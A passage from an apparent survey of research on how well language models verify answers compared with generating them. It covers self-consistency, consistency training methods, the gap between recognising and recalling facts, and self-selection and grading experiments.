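Response bias also affects the scores. In ten of the twelve tests, "yes" is always the consistent reply, so a judge that always said yes would get full marks on them. Li and colleagues had designed their measure to avoid this flaw. The correction for chance doesn't remove the bias, because it assumes that a judge with no understanding would say yes half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate a tendency to say yes from consistent use of concepts.

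Some models tend to be strict instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed only 39% of its lists in which every attribute was supposed to be true of an example, but 100% of its lists in which at least one was supposed to be false. A judge that found fault with every list would confirm 0% of the first kind and 100% of the second, so Sonnet's low score on the first kind may reflect strict judging more than an unstable grasp of the concepts.

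### Errors that a model repeats and approves

Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded any multiple-choice question that a model initially answered wrongly. Their self-consistency scores therefore provide little evidence about the most dangerous case for self-checking, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then judges it correct.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's wrong answer to a question and had the model answer the same question 15 more times with some randomness. If all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original, they called the original a *self-consistent error*. They tested nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up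 a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then showed four models their own answers, asked whether each was true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as a measure of confidence. When the wrong answers varied between attempts, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one 67% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For self-consistent errors, which asking again doesn't reveal because the model repeats them, the range fell to 53% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%.

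Another model may not share the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activity while it processed an answer. Adding a classifier that used a different model's activity improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons. These are small or old models, and the classifiers needed answers already labelled right or wrong. But the result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that checking helps most when the judge comes from a different model family.

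### Training a model to agree with itself

If a model contradicts itself, at least one of its two responses is wrong, so training it to be consistent might make it more accurate. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency directly, because ordinary training scores each response separately and can't penalise a contradiction between two of them. One of the objectives they propose is:

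objective = performance on data with known answers or rewards + λ × consistency

The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. Pres and colleagues keep the part with known answers to prevent trivial solutions, such as a model that approves everything. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users, regardless of what the users said.

Li and colleagues had tried training without known answers in 2023. In *consistency fine-tuning*, a model answers questions and then judges its answers. The researchers train the model only on the cases where the answer and the verdict agree, then repeat the process with the improved model. The idea is that an answer is more likely to be right if it passes the check. The table shows results for Alpaca-30B before this training and after three rounds. GPT-4 graded the answers for the last three tasks.

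| Task | Consistency before | Consistency after | Generation score before | Generation score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 72.7% |
| Changing an equation | 71.2% | 97.0% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Trivia questions | 79.9% | 96.4% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Staying in character | 49.0% | 98.0% | 41.8% | 83.7% |
| Rewriting in a style | 75.9% | 93.9% | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Harmful questions | 51.6% | 82.8% | 75.4% | 83.7% |

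Consistency rose on every task, by 29 points on average. The generation score rose by 10 points on average, but most of this came from the task of staying in character, and the average gain on the other five tasks was under 4 points. Judging accuracy improved on every task except changing an equation, where it was already 97%. A control model trained on all cases, whether or not answer and verdict agreed, became no more consistent, so the gain in consistency depended on filtering out the cases where they disagreed.

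On the equation-changing task, much of the consistency gained in training looks harmful. The generation score fell from 62.5% after the second round to 47.5% after the third, while consistency stayed at 97%. Half of the consistency test consisted of deliberately wrong answers. Even if every inconsistency occurred in the other half, the model must have approved at least 94% of its serious attempts. If only 47.5% of those were right, it approved nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones. If the published scores refer to the same prompts, as this calculation assumes, training largely removed the model's ability to reject its own mistakes on this task, although it still judged 96% of equations correctly when Li and colleagues measured judging accuracy separately.

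### Matching rankings

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, look at probabilities instead of single answers and verdicts. For each candidate answer, they calculate the log-odds that the model writes it and the log-odds that the model says "Yes" when asked whether it is correct:

generator score = log [P(answer) / (1 − P(answer))]

judge score = log [P(Yes) / P(No)]

In their view, a consistent model should show a high correlation between the two scores across all candidate answers, including those it would rarely write. One small model ranked "fruit" as the most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

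RankAlign trains the judge to rank answers in the same order as the generator. It takes pairs of answers and minimises this loss, in which σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to the difference:

loss = −log σ(β × [log P(Yes | likelier answer) − log P(Yes | less likely answer)])

The loss is small when the model is more likely to answer "Yes" for the answer it is more likely to generate. The formula doesn't take into account which answer is right. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The rank score is 100 if the right answer is always the most likely one, 50 if it is always second, and so on.

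| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Rank score before | Rank score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.76 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Finding a synonym | 0.58 | 0.77 | 17.9 | 0.02 |
| Predicting the last word | 0.06 | 0.60 | 79.0 | 52.9 |
| Trivia questions | 0.19 | 0.57 | 52.8 | 9.6 |

(The correlations for the last two tasks cover right answers only.)

RankAlign reliably improves agreement, but not accuracy. Agreement rose on all four tasks, but generation got much worse on three of them. Judging also got worse, with approval of right answers to trivia questions falling from 64% to 40% after training. These losses aren't inevitable, since the Llama models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested kept most of their generation accuracy on trivia questions and last words.

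### Rare answers that are right

A judge and a generator shouldn't always rank answers in the same order. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same thing, and a good judge approves both, but a good generator mostly writes the common one. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also measuring how likely the model is to write the same answer when asked for a wrong one:

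corrected score = log P(answer | asked for a right answer) − log P(answer | asked for a wrong answer)

Suppose a model is 99% sure that oganesson, an obscure element, is a noble gas. When asked for a noble gas, it names oganesson one time in a thousand if it believes the answer is right. When asked for something that isn't a noble gas, it names oganesson equally rarely if it believes oganesson isn't one. The probabilities of writing "oganesson" are then 0.99 × 0.001 and 0.01 × 0.001. The word's rarity cancels out when we divide them, leaving 99 to 1, the model's odds that oganesson is a noble gas. The correction is exact only if the model's beliefs are coherent and the word is equally rare in both situations, which Rodriguez and colleagues assume but can't check.

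Correcting the scores made a large difference even without training. Subtracting the answer's general probability, a simpler version of the same correction, raised the correlation between generator and judge from 0.16 to 0.44 for Gemma-2-9B on a test of following instructions. Part of the apparent disagreement therefore came from comparing the wrong quantities.

Their training method, FLORA, works in the opposite direction from RankAlign. It trains the generator to rank answers as the judge does, on tasks where the judge is better. It also uses some answers with known labels, so it doesn't train for agreement alone. With Gemma-4-31B on Python programming problems, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.76, and the chance that the generator scored a right program above a wrong one rose from 73% to 94%, compared with 87% for RankAlign. Judging accuracy stayed the same or improved in every setting.

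Ranking accuracy therefore rose along with agreement, though the labels may explain much of the gain. With Qwen-3.5-9B on the same programming problems, ordinary training on labelled answers achieved 94% and FLORA 89%. All of these figures measure how models rank programs and texts that the researchers supplied. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that models write correct answers more often after FLORA training.

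## Can a model recognise an answer that it cannot produce?

The sudoku argument doesn't apply to names and dates, yet models often judge facts better than they state them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides generation-verification gaps into three kinds. A *computational* gap exists where checking a solution is easier than finding one, as with sudoku. An *aesthetic* gap exists where someone can recognise good prose but can't write it, and there is no objective measure of quality. A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, for example between confirming that Paris is the capital of France and answering "What is the capital of France?"

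Facts are well suited to research on this question because experimenters can control which sentences a model learns a fact from. They can also test recognition simply, by showing the right answer among a few options. But it is hard to show that a model that picks the right option actually knew the answer.

### Words that a model fails to name

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models from 2024 a definition and asked for the word. The words, 1,503 English and 903 Chinese, came from dictionaries and excluded proper names. The researchers first had one of the six models, Qwen2.5-72B, rephrase the definitions so that no model could match a memorised dictionary entry, and list the synonyms that should also count as correct.

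A model failed a word only if none of its 21 attempts gave an acceptable answer. One attempt was its single most likely answer, and the other 20 were generated with some randomness. Failing doesn't prove that the model could never produce the word. A model with a 10% chance of producing a word on each random attempt would still miss it in all 20 about 12% of the time. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese words, which were harder.

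Each model then saw the definition with four options, in four different orders. Xia and colleagues counted a word as recognised if the model picked it in at least three orders, and as unrecognised if the model picked it in at most one. Among the words the models had failed to name, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

One definition described the belief that a country should manage its foreign relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but picked "unilateralism" from the four options in every order. When told that the word begins with "u", it wrote "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts, compared with none of 20 further attempts without the letter.

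Most cases are less clear-cut than this one, but throughout, recognising the right word was weak evidence that a model could supply it itself. The models recognised 89% of the English words they had failed to name, and about 98% of those they could name reliably.

### Why picking the right option proves little

A model can pass a four-option test by working out which option fits the definition best, even if it would never have produced the word itself. To measure this, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that fitted the definition fairly well but was not an acceptable answer. The models consistently chose the decoy in 28% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language. When the right word was put back, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. This difference doesn't measure stored knowledge, because the right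 word also fits the definition better than the decoy.

In a test with 300 capitals, chemical elements and multiplications, three of the four models recognised most of the answers they had failed to produce. But a model can reject a wrong product by estimating its size or checking its last digit, so recognising the right product doesn't show that the model had stored it.

The ratios also depend on how hard the recognition test is. They fell to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese when the three wrong options were chosen to resemble the definition as closely as possible. For four of the models, Xia and colleagues also tried counting a word as recognised only if the model could define it correctly as well, which lowered the ratios for these models from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese. Unrecognised words were in the majority in Chinese under the strictest count, which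 treats a word as unrecognised if the model fails either test or gives an unclear result.

### What the first letter adds

Xia and colleagues therefore put more weight on a test without options. After a model had failed a word 21 times, they told it the first letter, or the first character in Chinese, and let it try again. They compared the result with a *matched retry*, another 20 attempts at the same word without the hint. This comparison is necessary because the model produces some words on a second round by luck alone.

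The retry recovered 11.2% of the English words, while giving the model the correct first letter recovered 61.6%, a gain of about 50 points. In Chinese, the figures were 4.5% and 34.3%, a gain of about 30 points. The table separates the words by whether the model had recognised them.

| | English, recognised | English, unrecognised | Chinese, recognised | Chinese, unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
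| Retry without a hint | 11.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Correct first letter or character | 62.8% | 49.1% | 36.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 5.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Recognition did predict which words a model would produce on the retry, but the conditional difference was only 8 points in English. The first letter also recovered nearly half of the English words that the models had not recognised, so failing the four-option test doesn't prove that a word is missing. (The English figure for unrecognised words comes from only 159 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 63%.)

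The hint can't have helped mainly by showing which of several good answers the experimenters wanted. Three annotators checked 640 of the English definitions, and a majority judged that 330 of them fitted only one word. The gain from the first letter was about 50 points both for these definitions and for the other 310.

It is less clear how the first letter helps. It may help the model recall a stored word, as a reminder does for a person, or the model may search through words beginning with "u" until it finds one that fits. Xia and colleagues tried the same hint with invented words, and the models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases. The models were evidently not just assembling plausible strings of letters, but they could still have been searching among real words, since the prompt asked for a real word.

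Giving the first letter of a decoy produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of the English definitions, while giving the first letter of the right word produced the right word for 53% to 73% of them. A search would also favour the better-fitting word, so the most informative comparison is between right words and decoys that fit equally well. In English, the right words came out 62% of the time and the decoys 33%, but this comparison used only 44 definitions, and the true difference could be as small as 8 percentage points. In Chinese, there was practically no difference.

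The models had learned these words and could connect them to the definitions, whether by recall or by search, so 21 failures in a row did not prove that a model had not learned a word. Step-by-step reasoning without any hint also helped, by 31 points in English and 6 in Chinese when the models had five attempts.

### Answers that pruning pushed down the list

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with questions that a model could answer and then damaged the model, so that later failures would reflect a lost ability rather than one it never had. They used *pruning*, which sets some of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) to zero so that the model takes less computation to run. They pruned half of the weights in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it before and after on 200 questions in each of nine languages.

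Wen and colleagues followed the questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and in a multiple-choice test. After pruning, the model still got the multiple-choice version of many of them right but wrote a wrong answer. This happened for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

In these cases, the model usually still ranked the right answer near the top. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and at each step it ranks every token in its vocabulary, about 152,000 for this model. The first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 after pruning. For questions that the model had failed even before pruning, the median was 17. Wen and colleagues had the model always choose the top token, so it didn't produce the right answer even when that answer's first token ranked third.

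If the right answer is only slightly too low in the model's ranking of possible answers, some randomness should recover it. For 30.2% of 560 questions that the pruned model got wrong, at least one of ten random attempts produced the right answer. A search that followed the five most promising continuations recovered 20.2%. Random attempts recovered only about 20% of the original model's failures. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the top answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but hardly changed how often the right answer appeared in ten attempts (57.0% before pruning and 56.3% after).

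These recoveries are of limited use, because somebody still has to spot the right answer among the ten. Ten attempts also recovered far more of the failures in Swahili (59%) than in Bengali (12%), the language with the largest share of answers that the model could recognise but not produce. A slight drop in rank therefore seems a poor explanation for many of the Bengali failures.

In this experiment's multiple-choice test, Wen and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to write each of the four options, and counted the most likely one as its choice. They didn't ask the model which option was right, so the test didn't measure judgment in the usual sense. Suppose the model's most likely answers to a question are X, Y and the right answer, in that order. It will write X when it answers without options. But if neither X nor Y is among the four options, the right answer counts as its choice.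 The model can therefore pass the multiple-choice test without any separate ability to recognise right answers.

The model was also given the source passage, so this tested reading rather than memory. The wrong options were right answers to other questions, and many of them probably didn't appear in the passage. A model could do well by preferring an option that did. Making the wrong options more similar to the right one changed the results little, but those options also came from other questions.

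Pruning arguably did not remove some of the answers that were counted as lost. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong because it did not contain the expected text. One worked example in the prompt reduced the difference between the original and pruned models from 12.5 to 1.0 points in Arabic and from 23.5 to 5.5 in Swahili. The example may have brought back knowledge or only shown the model what kind of answer to give.

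Two other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, lost even more answers in this way (39% and 50%). In smaller Qwen3 models, however, pruning damaged multiple-choice results at least as much as written answers, which suggests that it had removed the knowledge itself. A later section covers how much this matters for the published scores of compressed models.

### Teaching a model invented facts

Neither experiment shows how a gap between recognising and producing an answer develops. This is hard to study with real facts, because nobody outside the developers knows how often those facts appeared in a model's training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre therefore invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded statements of each fact. This training included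 no questions about the facts.

In the first phase, *acquisition*, the researchers tested the models after each pass through the statements. All eight learned to confirm the facts before they could state them. Most eventually learned to do both, which closed the gap between the two abilities, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which developers normally use to track learning, fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

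In the second phase, *continual learning*, the models trained on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. Their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off. This plateau was higher in larger models and in models that had trained on the facts for longer.

In the third phase, *updating*, the researchers replaced the original answer in every statement with a new one and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models then gave the new one and almost never the old one. But when asked to check answers, they wrongly accepted the old one as well as the new one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. No training sentence had said that the old answer was now wrong. Ordinary text often omits this kind of information too. For example, an article about a new prime minister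 rarely mentions that the previous one has left office.

Confirming a fact is easier for a model than stating it, partly because the reply is simpler. To confirm a fact, the model only has to choose between "True" and "False", but to state it, the model has to spell out an unfamiliar name. If "Hoibalbali" takes five tokens and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will write the whole name correctly only about 33% of the time.

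The checking task may also have been too easy. The false statements that the paper describes combine an invented name with a real one, such as the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria. The models rejected such statements about as well before training as afterwards, so they learned only to accept the true ones. For this, they would need no more than a vague sense that two names had appeared together, or perhaps just familiarity with both names. A harder test would pair Hoibalbali with another of the invented diseases. Davidson and colleagues avoided this because they thought such a claim about imaginary things had no definite answer. Familiarity would also explain why the models accepted both the old and the new answer in the third phase.

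### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether large commercial models show the same pattern, using real facts that differ in how much people write about them. They asked several GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, since superseded, about S&P 500 share index closing values, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models had to state each figure, accept the correct figure and reject a slightly altered version.

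The models could both state and check the figures for well-covered events, but could do neither for little-known ones. For a range of events in between, mostly older share prices and basketball games, they were better at checking the figures than stating them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

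Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of such a game. If Alice is right and they ask the model about both scores, it will accept Alice's and reject Bob's 70% of the time, and do the reverse 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither. These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent. A general tendency to accept answers would not violate that assumption, but a confused memory of the game would.

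The overall averages give much weaker evidence of a gap. The last column of the table shows how well a model would check figures if it recognised only those it could state and flipped a coin for the rest.

| Model | States the figure correctly | Accepts true figures | Rejects false figures | Average of the two | Expected from stating plus coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
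| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

The last two columns are almost identical, so on average the apparent gap is about what guessing would produce. GPT 5.4 did better than guessing on the basketball games from around 2013, reaching 84% where coin flips would have brought it to 75%. Since its overall average is no better than expected, it must have done worse than expected on other figures.

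However, 50% may be too high a baseline for guessing. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model, averaged only 39%. The prompts asked both whether statements were correct and whether they were incorrect. If contradictory replies counted as mistakes, a guessing model would score below 50%, and some of the average gap would be real after all. Some models also refused to state figures they were unsure of, but none refused to check one, so part of the gap could reflect caution instead of missing knowledge.

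Davidson and colleagues looked for the multi-verse state in the American music charts, where the answer changes every week. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of correctly rejecting a song were about 40% lower if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. This resembles what happened with the invented facts, but the models may just have confused the dates. Gemini had about as much trouble rejecting songs from the following weeks as songs from the previous weeks, and a song that had not yet reached the position can't be an outdated answer.

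### Why the abilities separate for facts

The clearest evidence that models store facts they can't readily state comes from experiments that change only the prompt and always require the model to write the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this standard, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, these models still couldn't reliably answer ordinary questions about 26% to 34% of them.

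Those two figures overstate the difference somewhat, because one success was enough to count a fact as stored, whereas a model had to answer four questions correctly to count as knowing it. Two of the four asked for the fact in reverse. But even on questions that kept the original direction, GPT-5 failed for 17% of the facts it had stored. The gap between storage and recall was also wider for obscure facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could recall only 63% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 85% of those from popular ones, although it had stored 94.5% and 99.5% of them, respectively.

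Whether a model can produce a fact therefore depends on the prompt, as it did for the people in Muter's experiment who recalled surnames they had failed to recognise. A first letter, an opening paragraph and a list of options all provide more information than the question alone. Judging facts is easier than producing them mainly because the candidate answer acts as a reminder. Judging also removes competing answers, as in the pruning experiment, and doesn't require the model to spell out a rare name.

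Reverse questions show how a candidate answer can act as a reminder. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the rock band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but be unable to name the famous band that first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 answered 83% of the direct questions about stored facts and 74% of the reverse ones. In multiple-choice tests, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions. But a model that is given "Oasis" as an option can use the direct connection to recall where Oasis first played, then check whether it was the Boardwalk. It could therefore pass the test without having learned the connection in reverse.

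If a model has stored a fact but can't readily recall it, reasoning should help. In this study, reasoning let models trained to reason before answering recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't state directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. But in the study of share prices and basketball scores, more reasoning hardly changed how many figures the models could state, and it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false ones. The two results are compatible, because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues only raised it from low to medium. A basketball score also has few associations that could help a model recall it.

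When a multiple-choice test is the only evidence that a model has stored an answer, the model could plausibly have inferred the answer from the options instead. *GhazalBench* (2026) tested models on classical Persian poems and Shakespeare's sonnets. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 could complete almost none of the verses but picked the right continuation from three options well above chance. Partial memory of the poems could explain this, but so could inference. Every model tested did better when it also received a prose explanation of the poem's meaning, which would help even a reader who had never seen the poem pick the line that fits.

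The same doubt applies to tests of whether models know who wrote a scientific paper. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked three models who wrote 9,108 papers. By their measure, which counts both invented and missing names, the error rate was over 98% for rarely cited papers and under 37% for highly cited ones. They attribute most of the failures on rarely cited papers to poor retrieval, because the models could often recognise the authors in a multiple-choice test. But a title can hint at the authors' field or country, and a model could use such hints to choose between lists of names it has never seen together. Giving the first author and asking for the others would be a better test, because the model would have to supply those names itself.

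## Can a model produce correct answers and still misjudge answers?

A model can also answer a question correctly and then reject a right answer to it or approve a wrong one. Such items fall in the box "only the generation right". GPT-5, for example, filled every gap in Sieker and Zarrieß's stories correctly but misjudged 14% of the completed sentences.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) is the best-known early statement of the problem. Its hypothesis is that models learn to reproduce expert-like output without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always understand first. The claim compares models with people who generate equally well:

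if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

Here *g* is performance at generating, *u* is performance on tests of understanding, and ε is a margin large enough to matter.

The paper tests understanding in two ways. In *selective* tests, a model picks the correct response to a task from several candidates. In *interrogative* tests, it answers questions about something a model has written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

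On 10 of 13 language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 outperformed people at generating answers but did worse than people at selecting them. Selection accuracy depended heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the other summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Random guessing would have done better with five or fewer options.

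These results don't establish that models judge worse than they generate. A model that writes acceptable responses 85% of the time and selects correctly 90% of the time would fit the hypothesis if equally good human writers selected correctly 97% of the time. The two tasks were also scored differently, since workers could accept many written responses but only one option counted as right. In the interrogative tests, the researchers assumed, without measuring it, that people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

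In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had three models from 2023 answer 905 trivia questions and grade other models' answers. According to the published counts, on questions GPT-4 had answered correctly, it approved 79% of the right answers and rejected 80% of the wrong ones. On questions it had answered wrongly, it approved 35 of 45 right answers, or 78%. GPT-4 was therefore about as likely to approve a right answer whether or not it had answered the question correctly, although 45 cases are few. PaLM-2, a Google model, rejected only 16% of the wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly.

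### Choosing among its own answers

A model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones could improve by answering several times and keeping the best attempt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with mathematics problems, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. Each model answered a question several times and then chose the best of its own answers. The researchers compared the chosen answers with randomly picked ones:

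difference = score of the chosen answers − score of randomly picked answers

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing one. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the answers the models chose were not significantly better than the ones they produced. On average, the chosen answers scored 0.8 points lower in mathematics and 1.0 point lower in trivia.

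A difference of zero means that the model chose among its answers no better than chance, not that it judges and generates equally well. But even a good judge often has little room to improve on chance, because a model's answers to a question are often all right or all wrong. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions four times, and gets all four answers right on 70 questions, all four wrong on 20, and two right on the last 10. A random pick would be right on 75 questions on average, and a perfect judge would be right on 80, so even perfect judgment could add only 5 points.

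The test could also miss small gains. The two significant improvements, of 3.2 and 2.1 points, were both on the trivia set, which had 17,944 questions, while the set of open-ended instructions had only 160. Jiang and colleagues also scored an unreadable choice as if the model had picked its worst answer, which lowered the results. This may have contributed to LLaMA-2-7B's drop from 37% to 20% on trivia, the largest loss.

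The trivia result reversed when Jiang and colleagues replaced only the wrong answers, using correct answers to other questions. Models were then much better at choosing answers than at generating them. Wrong answers of this kind can be easy to dismiss because they don't fit the question, such as "Utah" when the question asks for a composer.

Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports a large gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it in newer models, tested on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model selected a correct attempt on only 41.9%.

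According to Jain, the model's choices recovered 36% of the improvement over a single attempt that a perfect judge would have achieved. This implies that a single attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and that selection gained about 7 points. By Jiang and colleagues' measure, this gain would count as successful self-judgment. Requiring only one correct answer in eight attempts is also a generous standard for generation, since a model that just meets it will usually give a wrong answer to a user who asks once.

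Jain found a larger gap for the stronger of the two models tested, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A stronger judge from another family improved selection by 3.5 points (three of the 86 problems), and a weaker one reduced it by 2.3 points (two problems).

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tests the effect of the judge's identity more carefully by keeping the candidate answers, the prompt and the decision rule the same. A model judging its own derivations called them sound about ten times as often as an independent judge did, and this excess approval made self-checking harmful overall.

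Choosing between answers and giving a yes-or-no verdict require different abilities. A judge that approves nearly everything gives poor verdicts, but it can still choose well if it is slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Another judge can give fairly accurate verdicts by approving answers to easy questions and rejecting answers to hard ones, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

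### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models that solve mathematics problems can also grade the reasoning in a solution. Their dataset, VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), contains solutions that reach the right answer but have one of four flaws:

- The problem no longer includes a fact that the solution uses.
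- The steps are in random order.
- An essential step is missing.
- The argument is circular or merely asserts the answer.

Nine models solved the original problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if a flawless solution received a 3 or a flawed one received less than 3. The researchers also recruited 195 people in the US, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

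| | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | at least 94.7% |
| Grading flawless solutions | 83.1% | at least 90.5% |
| Grading solutions with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer | 80.3% | at least 97.4% |
| Grading solutions with flawed reasoning and the right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

People graded the VAIR solutions only 6 points less accurately than they solved problems. The lowest score among the models, 25.2%, belongs to o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. GPT-5 scored 51.6% and Claude Fable 5 was best with 83.4%. (Sun and colleagues gave 48% as the low for frontier models in the first version of the paper.)

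In these results, the models often solved a problem but misgraded a solution to it. GPT-5 misgraded 48.4% of the VAIR solutions but failed to solve at most 5.3% of the problems. If these flawed solutions were spread evenly over the problems, GPT-5 misgraded a solution to a problem it could solve in at least 43% of cases. The experiment can't show whether correct grading predicts correct solving, because the models hardly ever failed to solve a problem.

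The 6-point gap overstates how well people compare with the models. Claude Fable 5 detected more of the flaws than people did and wrongly marked down fewer flawless solutions. Its gap between solving and grading is larger only because it solves nearly all the problems. People also graded only school-level problems, while the models' set included harder ones, on which the models did worse.

Some of the flaws are open to dispute. Models did worst on solutions with a missing step, and people were close to chance on these too. Textbooks often skip steps, so a grader may reasonably think a reader can fill the gap. But the prompt included six graded examples and an instruction to take marks off such solutions, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the failures.

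In one circular solution, a student works out how many trucks Jeff has, given that he has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that the answer is 20. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, crediting the student with an equation that does not appear in it. Sun and colleagues treat this as inventing an excuse for a flaw. But the student does write that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make up the set of 60. This is a valid check of the answer, and some teachers might accept it even though the rest of the solution is nonsense.

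The failure also occurs outside mathematics. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems, models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at producing them. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed small errors in solutions that were nearly correct. Giving them explicit criteria improved their judgments.

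Models can also err towards rejection. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. A program that accepts only one way of completing a task will reject other valid solutions, even if the model that wrote it would have approved them on reading.

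### Checking only the final answer

Sun and colleagues attribute the VAIR failures to *answer confirmation bias*. A model that can easily solve a problem works out the answer, sees that the solution reaches the same answer, and overlooks or excuses the flawed steps.

Three kinds of evidence support this. The first is the models' written reasoning, which another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted into categories. Judges often solved the problem themselves before looking at the solution. They also often missed flaws or made up justifications for them, but much less often when the final answer was wrong. Haiku's labels matched human labels in 74 of 100 cases, and only summaries of the reasoning were available for some models.

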